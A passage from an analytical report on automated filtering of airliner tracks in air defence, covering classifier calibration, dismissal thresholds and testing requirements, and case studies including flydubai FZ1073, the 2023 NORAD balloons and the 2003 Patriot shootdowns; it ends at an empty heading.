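Bhutia and colleagues tested evidential reasoning on simulated tracks and moved conflicting weight to pairs of similar types, such as "bomber or airliner". This cut misclassified one-second pieces of bomber tracks from 475 to 251, out of about 2,000. Overall accuracy rose from 85 per cent with Dempster's rule to 88 per cent. Part of the gain comes from the generous scoring, but an answer of "bomber or airliner" would at least not rule out a bomber.

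Peri's comparison suggests that neither the Bayesian nor the evidential method is always better. He simulated four types of target and gave each classifier either the right or the wrong assumptions about the targets' signals. The Bayesian classifier generally did better. With different evidential weights, the two performed equally well under the right assumptions, and the evidential classifier did slightly better under the wrong ones. The designers' choice of weights therefore mattered as much as the theory. A Bayesian system can also handle contradictions, as Bodenmüller's does by alerting the operator when one source makes a class very likely and another makes it very unlikely.

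### The dismissal rule

Once each track has a probability, the choice between dismissing and checking it depends on which has the lower expected loss. Let p be the probability that the track is not an airliner, L the loss from dismissing such a track, and c the loss from checking any track. For simplicity, suppose that a check always gives the right answer.

| | The track is an airliner | The track is not an airliner | Expected cost |
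|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | 0 | L | pL |
| Check | c | c | c |

Dismissing a track has the lower expected loss when pL is below c, or equivalently when p is below c/L. If L is 10,000 times c, p must be below 1 in 10,000 for dismissal. The track with a matching flight plan and airliner-like motion has a p of about 1 in 7,700, so it narrowly stays on the list. Accounting correctly for the second radar doesn't change this result, but treating it as independent evidence would get the track dismissed.

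L is an average, since most aircraft that aren't airliners are harmless. If one in 100 non-airliners is hostile, and missing a hostile aircraft is a million times as bad as making one check, L is 10,000c. Someone has to choose these values because they can't be derived mathematically.

Bodenmüller's system uses a larger version of the same calculation. Its loss table has a row for each identity the system could recommend, such as neutral or hostile, and a column for each true class, such as enemy military or non-aligned civil. The system multiplies each loss by the probability of the class in its column, adds up each row and recommends the identity with the lowest total. When the totals are too close to decide between identities, Bodenmüller advises using fixed rules.

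#### Airliners left on the list

The simple rule leaves out an opposite risk: crews may fire on an airliner that is still unidentified. Let q be the extra chance of this because the airliner stayed on the list, and A the loss if it happens. Keeping a track then costs c + (1 − p)qA, so dismissal is cheaper when

p < (c + qA)/(L + qA)

Suppose A also equals a million checks. If q is one in a million, qA equals c and the threshold for p roughly doubles, to 0.0002. If q is one in 100,000, the threshold rises to about 0.0011.

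This argument for dismissing more tracks holds only if dismissal makes an airliner safer. A dismissed track stays on the display, and dismissal does not give it a neutral identity, so q may be close to zero if crews choose targets from the display. Because q is also very hard to estimate, and a high guess could justify dismissing almost any track, designers should not use it to loosen the threshold without evidence.

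#### Why a check costs more in a mass attack

On a quiet day, a check may take only a minute of an operator's spare time, but in a mass attack it takes that minute away from another track. Suppose a crew has 60 tracks and time to check only 20. If checking one track means skipping another that has a 2 per cent chance of not being an airliner, the check carries an expected loss of 0.02L. The rule then dismisses any track with a p below 0.02, which is 200 times the earlier threshold.

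Raising L for every track would not change that threshold, because c now consists of the same loss and rises with it. Only more time, more sensors or better evidence would reduce p among the dismissed tracks. When effort is this scarce, the rule means checking the tracks with the highest p first.

The German prototype and Bodenmüller's system both store separate loss tables for different alert states. Bodenmüller's also switches tables when an aircraft enters a self-defence zone. Commanders can therefore discuss the loss values in advance instead of improvising them under attack.

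#### When a score is not a probability

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 1 per cent of the tracks with a p of 1 per cent are not airliners. A classifier can rank tracks well without being calibrated. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats ranking and calibration as separate qualities and notes that accurate modern classifiers can be poorly calibrated. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), classifiers often give over-confident probabilities. If tracks scored at 0.0001 had a true probability of 0.001, the filter would wrongly dismiss ten times as many tracks as its designers expected.

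Training methods can add to the problem because developers often rebalance their data so that a classifier sees enough rare military aircraft. Suppose they train it on equal numbers of airliners and other aircraft, but only 2 per cent of real tracks are not airliners. The odds that a track is not an airliner are then 49 times lower in operation than in training, so an estimated 1 per cent probability that a track is not an airliner should be corrected to about 0.02 per cent.

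*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) explains that this correction is exact only if rebalancing leaves the features of each class unchanged. A popular technique called SMOTE changes those features because it creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. In one test, the correction barely changed the average calibration error, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores to match outcomes in separate data, repaired the calibration.

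Some developers change the mix of training examples to reflect the costs of errors. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows how to calculate the right mix for two classes, but argues that changing the mix has little effect on some standard classifiers. Estimating p and then applying the costs is simpler, and it lets commanders change the costs without retraining the classifier.

### What it costs to halve the list

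Zhao tested six methods of filtering on 340,000 ADS-B tracks. Dismissing the half that the neural network ranked most likely to be commercial would halve the workload. Of the tracks in that half, 99.44 per cent were commercial, but about 950 were not, so the filter would wrongly dismiss one in seven of the roughly 6,750 non-commercial tracks.

Differences between the methods that looked tiny as percentages become much larger when counted this way:

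| Method | Non-commercial tracks in the top half | Share of all non-commercial tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 952 | 14% |
| Decision tree | 1,156 | 17% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 1,156 | 17% |
| Random forest | 1,241 | 18% |
| Soar-RL | 1,309 | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | 1,649 | 25% |

Naive Bayes would dismiss about 70 per cent more non-commercial tracks than the neural network.

Even with the neural network, the gain for the operator is modest. Dismissing the top half of the tracks would raise the proportion that are non-commercial from one in 50 to one in 29. The top half has an average p of 0.0056, 56 times the example threshold of 0.0001, so dismissing all of it would be worthwhile only if L were less than about 180 times c.

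Most of the 950 tracks may not be hostile, since a routine military flight would count as non-commercial. But the count leaves out any private jets labelled as commercial, and dismissing those would also be wrong.

Zhao's results cover only the two halves, so they do not show whether a smaller group, such as the top tenth, would be pure enough to dismiss. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found that papers at major machine-learning conferences rely heavily on such measures, which use a fixed threshold or the top of a ranking. They recommend measuring the quality of probabilities across many thresholds and base rates. That would suit an airliner filter, because its threshold and base rate can both change within a day.

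### When the mix of traffic changes

If airlines cancelled 95 per cent of their flights and nothing else changed, the non-commercial share in Zhao's test would rise from 2 per cent to about 29 per cent. Military flights would probably increase at the same time.

Suppose non-commercial tracks rose to 30 per cent and the neural network kept the same threshold and error rates. It would dismiss 14.1 per cent of non-commercial tracks and 50.7 per cent of commercial ones. Out of 100,000 tracks:

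| | 2% non-commercial | 30% non-commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial tracks dismissed | About 49,700 | About 35,500 |
| Non-commercial tracks dismissed | About 280 | About 4,200 |
| Non-commercial share of dismissed tracks | 0.56% | About 11% |

The filter would save less work, and each dismissal would be about 19 times as likely to be wrong, even though the classifier was no worse.

If only the base rate has changed, the filter can correct for it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, gives the calculation. The likelihood ratio stays the same, so the software replaces the old base rate with the new one and recalculates p. If the original odds were wrong by some factor, the corrected odds will be wrong by the same factor. For example, if the true odds that a track is not an airliner are three times the estimate, an estimated p of 0.0001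 should be 0.0003, and an estimated p of 0.10 should be 0.25.

Someone still has to supply the new base rate. Methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* estimate it from the classifier's scores on new cases, without knowing their true classes. Bodenmüller's system raises an alert when the sensor data make a class very likely but the Force Mix Ratio makes it very unlikely. The cause could be an outdated base rate, a faulty sensor or an unusual aircraft.

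A new base rate cannot correct for changes in the evidence. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested a classifier of mass-shooting risk on records from a different source. Even with the correct base rate, the classifier identified none of the highest-risk cases, because the new records no longer contained the information it needed. An airliner filter could have a similar problem if jamming removed broadcasts or airspace closures forced airliners onto unfamiliar routes.

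Commercial traffic patterns also change gradually in peacetime. Rowe, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Combat Identification of Interesting Aircraft*, observed that commercial aircraft were flying in fixed air lanes less often, so a likelihood ratio for "keeps to an air lane" based on older traffic would be wrong.

### Permanent dismissal, ranking and reversible dismissal

The simplest filter evaluates each track once, and any dismissal is permanent. This saves the most work, but if an aircraft leaves its route 20 minutes after its track is dismissed, nobody will check it unless an operator happens to notice.

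Ranking keeps every track on the list and puts the least airliner-like ones first. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because only their order matters. If operators first checked the half of the tracks that the neural network ranked least airliner-like, they would find 86 per cent of the non-commercial ones. They would find the rest by checking the other half, but if they ran out of time, the unchecked tracks would in practice be dismissed without anyone having decided that the risk was acceptable.

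In reversible dismissal, the software takes a track off the list but keeps evaluating it. It puts the track back if p rises too far or if new evidence contradicts the old. If this catches a fraction r of the wrong dismissals in time, the expected loss falls from pL to p(1 − r)L. Catching 90 per cent would raise the acceptable p from 0.0001 to 0.001, ignoring any loss from the extra alerts.

The value of r is easy to overestimate. Monitoring works when an aircraft changes its behaviour or a better sensor observes it. A military transport that flies like an airliner throughout its journey gives the software nothing new to detect. Developers therefore have to measure r on tracks that the filter wrongly dismissed, rather than on all non-airliners.

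Counting the same evidence more than once can also keep a wrongly dismissed track from returning to the list. Suppose the motion classifier runs once a minute and the filter treats each airliner-like result as new evidence. After six such results, the odds that the track is an airliner rise from 855 to 1 to about 450 million to 1. Later evidence that cut these odds by a factor of 1,000 would still leave them at about 450,000 to 1, and the track would stay dismissed. If the filter had counted the motion evidence only once, the odds would have risen to 7,695 to 1. The same later evidence would then cut them to about 8 to 1, and the track would return to the list.

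Bhutia and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined evidence about an aircraft's intent over time. With Dempster's rule, early evidence had too much influence and accuracy was 85 per cent. They then had the software discard the accumulated evidence and start again whenever a new observation differed from it by more than a set limit, and accuracy rose to 93 per cent. A filter could use the same method to return a track to the list, though the limit would have to be high enough that ordinary turns and descents did not exceed it.

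Too many returns would cancel out the saving. If the software re-evaluated 90 dismissed airliners every ten seconds and wrongly returned a track once in 1,000 evaluations, it would add about 32 tracks to the list every hour. Using two thresholds reduces the number of wrong returns. For instance, the filter might dismiss a track when p falls below 0.0001 but return it only when p rises above 0.001, so that small fluctuations in p don't move the track on and off the list.

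Monitoring should also cover the sources, since one faulty source could cause many wrong dismissals. Krüger simulated an air surveillance system and counted how often each source disagreed with the others over the latest 100 classifications. His best test detected 90.2 per cent of failing sources and correctly cleared 88.0 per cent of healthy ones. But only about 5 per cent of the sources were failing, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. An alarm would therefore justify pausing dismissals that relied on the source while someone examined it, but not switching the source off automatically.

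### How much testing a low error rate needs

To show that wrong dismissals are rare, a developer has to test the filter on many aircraft that are not airliners. If the filter wrongly dismisses a fraction e of them, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Seeing no errors in 3,000 tests therefore supports an error rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, the upper limit on the error rate after n tests without an error is about 3/n. A single error in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

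The rate a filter needs depends on the traffic. Suppose it dismisses 90 per cent of airliners, and the average p among dismissed tracks has to stay below 0.0001:

| Share of tracks that are not airliners | Highest acceptable rate of wrong dismissal | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 1,200 | About 3,700 |
| 30% | About 1 in 4,800 | About 14,000 |

Recording that many tracks is possible, since Zhao's single test day contained about 6,750 non-commercial ones. Finding enough independent tracks is harder, because if the filter misclassifies an aircraft as commercial once, it will probably do so again on the same route. Suppose 3,000 tracks come from 100 aircraft with 30 flights each, and the correlation between results for the same aircraft is 0.5. Under the formula that Shao and colleagues use for dependent sources, each aircraft's 30 flights are equivalent to about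 two independent tests, and the whole set to about 190. An error-free result would then support a limit of only about 1.5 per cent on the error rate.

Public data include too few aircraft of some types for a strong test. The Classi-Fly data, for example, contain 921 fighters. Even if each counted as an independent test and the filter made no mistakes, the result would support only an error rate below about 1 in 300. Adding thousands of light aircraft would improve the overall figure but provide no more evidence about fighters, so developers need a separate error rate for each type that matters.

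## Airliners that become threats, and threats that resemble airliners

Even a filter that never mistook another aircraft for an airliner could dismiss a dangerous track. On 30 September 2026, flydubai flight FZ1073 was flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with more than 170 people aboard when the co-pilot attacked the captain. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 on a scheduled service, so "airliner" remained the correct label throughout the flight.

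An aircraft's type stays the same throughout a flight, but the intent behind the flight depends on who is at the controls and can change in seconds. A filter can therefore identify the type once, but it has to keep checking for signs that something is wrong.

### Flight FZ1073

Most of the timings come from two sources. The Straits Times' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the time of the first visible sign of trouble. AirNav Radar's *Flydubai FZ1073 diverts to Tabuk after mid-air cockpit incident* gives the emergency codes the transponder sent, which the flight-tracking company recorded.

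| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:05 | The flight leaves Dubai |
| 05:21 | In Saudi airspace, the aircraft turns sharply and dives twice |
| 05:28:48 | The transponder sends 7700, the code for a general emergency |
| About 05:35 | The code changes to 7500, for unlawful interference |
| After 05:35 | The aircraft turns west, briefly enters Jordanian airspace, then turns back towards Tabuk in Saudi Arabia and returns to code 7700 |
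| About 06:58 | AirNav Radar receives the last broadcast as the aircraft lands at Tabuk |

The reports differ on the size of the dive. The Straits Times gives a fall of more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds, while Israel National News' *Flydubai plane plunged 20,000 feet during midair emergency* (2026) describes a descent from about 34,000 feet to 14,000. The larger figure may cover both dives. An Israeli official also said the transponder was off for nearly half an hour, but did not say when.

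According to Xinhua's *UAE says flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport* (2026), the UAE's attorney-general said a flydubai co-pilot had planned to crash into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion. He allegedly used two earlier flights to learn the route. Prosecutors say he confessed with his lawyer present, and they are still investigating whether anyone helped him.

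#### Israel's response

Two unnamed Israeli sources told CBS News that Israel was ready to shoot the aircraft down, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Israel was prepared to shoot down flydubai flight amid attempted hijacking*. After the dive, the Israeli air force called the cockpit and got no reply. Israel then convened a committee, scrambled fighters and closed its airspace. It recalled the fighters once the airliner had turned towards Saudi Arabia.

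"Ready" here means that several steps remained. If the flight had continued past a set distance, the fighters would have entered Jordanian airspace and flown alongside to look into the cockpit and cabin. The prime minister and defence minister would have made the final decision only if officials had concluded that the aircraft was hijacked, and whoever controlled it had stayed silent and made no demands.

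The sources put the airliner about 400 miles (640 kilometres) from Israel when it turned away. That is hard to reconcile with the tracking data, which place the turn over Jordan, because no part of Jordan is more than 400 kilometres from Israel. The sources may have meant an earlier turn. The difference matters because an airliner at 230 metres per second needs 46 minutes to cover 640 kilometres but at most 29 minutes to reach Israel from Jordan.

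The captain said that he opened the cockpit door during one of the dives and that passengers then overpowered the co-pilot. If so, the danger had probably passed before the aircraft sent its first emergency code. To a distant observer, the flight would have looked most threatening around 05:35, when it sent the hijack code and turned west, but by then the people in control were probably trying to land it safely. Ameesha S reports in *Flydubai Mayday* that controllers first directed the aircraft towards Jordan and that it reportedly had trouble getting clearance to land. Saudi Arabia says it granted clearance.

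### What a filter would have needed to notice

If a filter had dismissed FZ1073 soon after take-off, a more careful check at that stage would have made no difference, because the aircraft was the flight it appeared to be. The airline's own checks on the co-pilot had also found nothing.

The filter's main calculation would not have returned the track to the list either, because a dive barely changes the probability that a track is an airliner. A very accurate classifier would have kept filtering out FZ1073 throughout the attack. To catch such a case, the filter needs a separate test for abnormal behaviour that can return a track to the list no matter how certain its type is.

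The dive was the first chance to apply such a test. At its steepest, the aircraft was losing about 544 feet a second, so a radar that updated every ten seconds would have recorded a drop of more than 5,000 feet between detections. A filter that relied on an emergency code would have reacted about seven minutes later, and an airliner at cruising speed can fly 97 kilometres in that time. That delay would have left no time to spare if an attack had begun 100 kilometres away, though it would have if the attack had begun 640 kilometres away.

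Someone in the cockpit must also be able and willing to send an emergency code, so its absence does not show that a flight is safe. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli aviation security procedures prompted by flydubai attempted hijacking* explains that a distress signal automatically activates Israel's systems, even when the aircraft is well outside Israeli airspace.

The filter can detect a dive only if a sensor is tracking the aircraft. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar near sea level can detect an aircraft at 34,000 feet out to about 420 kilometres, but one at 14,000 feet only to about 270. FZ1073, at 640 kilometres, would have been beyond the range of such a radar in Israel, so the first warning probably came from broadcasts, foreign controllers or an airborne radar. A diving airliner closer in could drop below the radar's horizon and disappear from the display. A filter should therefore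 also treat the unexpected loss of a dismissed track as a warning, instead of deleting the track.

The plan that prosecutors describe would have been much harder to detect than what happened. Its target was the flight's own destination, so the aircraft could have stayed on its route until shortly before the attack. Israel requires inbound pilots to identify themselves with an agreed code at two points, but the code confirms only that a flight is authorised, as FZ1073 was. A filter that relies on observing the aircraft from outside could therefore have given little warning.

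### Events that should return a track to the list

Ben Kimon (2026), in *From secret orders to fighter jets*, lists the situations that the Israeli military rehearses: a civilian aircraft leaves its route, fails to answer the radio, sends a distress signal or is suspected of being hijacked. An airliner filter could use much the same events, plus descents and lost tracks, though all of these usually have innocent causes.

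| Event | Common innocent causes | Evidence that helps to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the route | Storms, closed airspace, diversion to another airport | Whether nearby flights also turn, and what controllers have cleared |
| Lost radio contact | Wrong frequency, failed radio | Whether the aircraft stays on its route and answers on another frequency |
| Emergency code | Mechanical trouble, a sick passenger, a wrong setting | The crew's explanation |
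| Unexplained descent | Loss of cabin pressure | How fast the aircraft descends and where it levels off |
| Lost track or broadcast | Radar horizon, jamming, failed transponder | Whether another sensor still detects the aircraft |

Leaving the route is the weakest sign, especially in wartime. Flights in the Middle East were often rerouting because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. A pilot told Reuters that this was probably why FZ1073 carried a spare crew, the off-duty pilots who landed it. Storms and airspace closures tend to move many flights at once, so a filter can compare each flight with others nearby. An airliner that turns alone, with no new clearance, deserves more attention than one of 20 going round the same storm.

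Lost contact is also usually harmless. On 30 June 2026, Israel scrambled two fighters towards an Electra Airways flight from Poland after controllers lost contact with it over the Mediterranean. The Jerusalem Post's *Jets scrambled as Ben Gurion Airport loses contact with commercial aircraft* reports that contact resumed and that the military ruled out a security incident. Israeli media also reported a change of route near Cyprus and mentioned a cockpit button that signals a hijacking. A flight can therefore show two or three of these signs without being under attack.

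The speed of a descent is more informative. After losing cabin pressure, an airliner usually descends to about 10,000 feet at about 6,000 feet a minute, so a descent from 34,000 feet takes about four minutes. FZ1073 fell about five times as fast. A filter could return both flights to the list but mark the faster descent as urgent. A rule that ignored every descent with a plausible medical or mechanical explanation would save few checks, because such descents are rare.

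Requiring two signs before returning a track would sharply reduce checks. Suppose 1,000 airliners cross an area in a day, 10 per cent leave their planned routes and 1 per cent miss a radio call. Returning a track for either reason would add nearly 110 checks, while requiring both would add only one if the two events were unrelated. But the second sign may come too late or not at all. A sensible compromise is to return a track at once for an emergency code, an extreme descent or an unexplained loss, and to require a second sign after an ordinary change of route.

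Designers can make these triggers fairly sensitive because a returned track only needs someone to look at it, and an operator might resolve it with one call to a civil controller. *The IDF order activated during the flydubai hijack attempt* (Ben Kimon, 2026) notes that a technical fault or a medical emergency can also activate the Israeli procedure, and the air force says that activation does not necessarily mean a security incident. A track's return to the list should not necessarily mean one either.

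### Military aircraft among airliners

Military transports and tankers built like airliners are among the aircraft that a filter is most likely to dismiss by mistake, though they are usually not among the most dangerous. Other military aircraft look nothing like airliners but fly close to them. In March 2014, a Scandinavian Airlines jet that had just left Copenhagen came close to a Russian reconnaissance aircraft flying without a transponder signal near Malmö in Sweden. Swedish officials reported another encounter that December, although Russia said its aircraft had kept a safe distance. The European Union's aviation safety agency reviewed such encounters in 2015 and found that they had increased, particularly over the Baltic. It recommended giving civil controllers access to military radar data, because a display that relies on transponder replies does not show aircraft that send none.

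Governments sometimes accuse military pilots of flying close to airliners deliberately. In February 2020, Russia's defence ministry accused Israeli fighters of using an Airbus A320 approaching Damascus as cover during an air raid. It said the airliner, with 172 people aboard, had diverted to a Russian-run base to avoid Syrian anti-aircraft fire. Syrian missiles had put the airliner at risk whether or not the Israeli pilots meant to use it as cover. Because Russia was Syria's ally, its account of the pilots' motives is weak evidence.

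In both situations, a filter has to avoid assigning the airliner's identity to a nearby aircraft. One broadcast should clear only one track, and any second track nearby should stay on the list. If the radar cannot separate the two aircraft, the filter should keep their combined track on the list until the radar can.

### The incentive to imitate

An adversary who knows that defenders dismiss airliners has a reason to imitate one. This makes the filter's statistics less reliable, because they come from traffic recorded when most military crews had no reason to imitate airliners.

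Suppose that 95 per cent of airliners pass a test and only 1 per cent of hostile aircraft do. In an air picture with 90 airliners and two hostile aircraft, the odds that a given aircraft is an airliner rather than hostile are 45 to 1 before the test and 4,275 to 1 if it passes. If hostile aircraft imitate airliners well enough that half of them pass, the odds after passing are only about 86 to 1. The filter still recognises real airliners just as well, so evaluating it on ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem.

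Designers can make airliners harder to imitate by requiring at least one physical measurement, such as an engine signature, before the system dismisses a track in a dangerous area. They can also keep the exact thresholds secret, though an adversary may still infer the general rule from which tracks defenders ignore.

Randomly checking dismissed tracks makes the filter less predictable. If operators checked 5 per cent of 84 dismissed tracks, they would have about four more tracks to examine. A threat imitating an airliner would still have a 95 per cent chance of escaping the random check, so the direct protection is small. The larger benefit is that the checks show, over time, how often dismissals are wrong.

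Imitation also endangers real passengers, because defenders who have encountered a threat posing as an airliner have reason to doubt genuine airliners. International law restricts feigning civilian status for this reason, but designers of a filter cannot assume that every adversary will obey.

### The balloons of 2023

Air defences filtered their radar data by fixed rules long before anyone proposed machine learning for the task. In early 2023, the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) discovered that one such rule had been hiding objects from its operators.

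On 4 February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Over three days the following weekend, fighters shot down three smaller objects off Alaska, over Canada's Yukon and over Lake Huron. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, explained the sudden increase at a Pentagon briefing on 12 February, reproduced in *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (Erickson, 2023). Radar systems use "velocity gates" to discard echoes from slow objects, which would otherwise flood operators with clutter. The small objects drifted at about wind speed.

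Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier of NORAD told Canadian members of parliament (openparliament.ca) that NORAD had originally set up its sensors for long-range aircraft and had also worked on detecting cruise missiles. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD reanalysed its data and adjusted the filter to admit slower objects with weaker echoes. Pelletier said this change probably made the later detections possible.

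VanHerck was a little more cautious, because operators were also on heightened alert. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) likewise says that the radar changes may "at least partly" explain the increase. NORAD changed its radar settings and became more alert at about the same time, so the episode cannot show how much each contributed.

The filter does not fully explain the case of the large balloon either. According to the Heritage Foundation (2024), VanHerck testified that radars in Alaska detected it on 28 January, before NORAD changed the settings. Erickson (2023) notes in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* that NORAD had missed four earlier balloons. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes VanHerck calling those failures a "domain awareness gap" and reports that the intelligence community had detected the balloons.

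#### The cost of seeing more

The three shootdowns are the clearest count of what the wider settings brought in, but they don't measure the number of extra tracks, for which Pelletier gave no figure. He warned that lower thresholds risked more false contacts, since radar can pick up birds and perhaps windblown dust. Even under the old settings, fighters had sometimes taken off in response to such contacts, and VanHerck said commanders later attributed some of them to birds or weather.

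Investigating a single extra track could take a great deal of effort. On 11 February, NORAD detected an object about 70 miles north of the US border and sent F-15s from Oregon and a tanker from Washington state. They arrived more than two hours after the first detection and failed to find the object before dark, and then the radar lost it too. Several hours later an intermittent contact, probably the same object, appeared farther east. The operation that ended over Lake Huron involved fighters from Wisconsin, a tanker from Pittsburgh and a radar plane from Oklahoma, while Canada sent two more fighters and another tanker.

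The objects may have been harmless. Task & Purpose reports that one could have been a hobby balloon launched by the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade. VanHerck saw no hostile act or intent in any of the three and could not say what they were. The government had them shot down partly because they flew low enough to endanger airliners. It had waited until the Chinese balloon, whose origin it knew, was over water before shooting it down, because that balloon flew too high to threaten civil aviation and was large enough for its debris to be dangerous on the ground.

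The speed filter and an airliner filter each depend on an assumption about what a threat looks like, and neither filter's output shows when that assumption is no longer true. But the speed filter removes an echo before it becomes a track, so an operator never sees it and cannot restore it, whereas a dismissed airliner stays on the display. To keep that advantage, an airliner filter should also store the data behind each dismissal, so that analysts can rerun past traffic under new settings and count the extra checks those settings would require before operators have to do them.

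## How operators respond to automated identification

An airliner filter should help operators by leaving them fewer tracks to identify, so they can give each one more attention. The closest experimental test comes from outside air defence. In *FocusAdapt* (2026), a study of software that hides distracting objects, participants arranged a room and assembled blocks among different amounts of clutter. They worked faster and reported less mental effort when there was little clutter, and also when only part of it was missing. With little clutter, they spent a larger share of their time looking at relevant objects in four of the subtasks.

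Those participants could ignore the clutter without harm, but an operator who ignores tracks the system has dismissed as airliners may miss one that is not an airliner. A fair test of the claim has to measure attention to the dismissed tracks as well as to the remaining ones.

### Workload and vigilance

In the invented air picture of 100 aircraft, 93 do not answer the military query, and the filter dismisses 84 of them. If identifying a track takes 30 seconds, the filter cuts the operator's work from about 47 minutes to 4.5. Checking each dismissal for ten seconds would add 14 minutes, and checking each for 30 seconds would take the operator as long as working without the filter. Operators therefore save time only if they accept most dismissals without a full check. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the same tension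 in military AI generally, where systems that reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over too much judgement.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The filter should make vigilance easier for the tracks that stay on the list, because the proportion that are hostile rises from two in 93 to one in nine. Supervising the dismissed tracks becomes much harder. If one dismissal in 10,000 is wrong and an operator reviews 84 an hour, the operator will encounter a wrong one about once every 119 hours, or 15 eight-hour shifts.

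In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for long periods in which nothing unusual happens, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to stay alert. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. He also warns that long periods of correct operation make crews complacent, so they skip checks they would otherwise make.

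### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The main risk with a filter is errors of omission, because a wrongly dismissed track produces no alert and drops off the operator's work list.

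Better software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate filter can still be safer overall. Suppose a filter makes 100 wrong dismissals and operators catch half, so 50 get through. If an improved version makes only ten and operators catch just one, nine get through. A developer who assumed that operators would still catch half would expect only five.

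Operators can also trust the filter too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They may re-identify every airliner it dismissed and lose the time it was meant to save, which matters most during an attack. A crew can swing between too much trust and too little after a single conspicuous error.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The batteries' role was to stop ballistic missiles rather than provide general air defence, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

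A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's descent happened to meet the classification criteria, which covered many kinds of missile from around the world. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the board of inquiry, which thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to fit the known Iraqi threat.

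The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They queried the aircraft by IFF and got no reply. The aircraft's transponder had a fault that its pilots did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

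The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article, puts three minutes between the classification and the jet's destruction, though that period may include more than the decision. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

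On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the other units "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

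Hawley instead attributes the track to radar interference and believes that the interceptor, with no missile there to hit, homed in on the jet. After the Tornado accident, batteries had put their launchers on standby to give commanders a second look before firing. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. If Hawley is right, the new safeguard failed because an operator did not know, or forgot, which mode the system was in.

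According to Central Command, the crews treated agreement between units as confirmation. If the same interference or classification rules had misled both batteries, the crews were in effect counting the same evidence twice.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed these shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition flights, or about 4,600 flights per missile. If each of about 60 batteries had observed every flight, they would have had some 2.5 million chances to make a mistake, so two shootdowns would imply an error rate below one in a million. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also emphasises how hard it was to pick out a few missiles among so many friendly aircraft.

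The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. More control alone would not have been enough, because operators who have learned to trust the system may approve its proposals without question. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

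After the F/A-18 shootdown, according to Hawley, the US Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, though by chance no more missiles came.

### "Whatever is left must be hostile"

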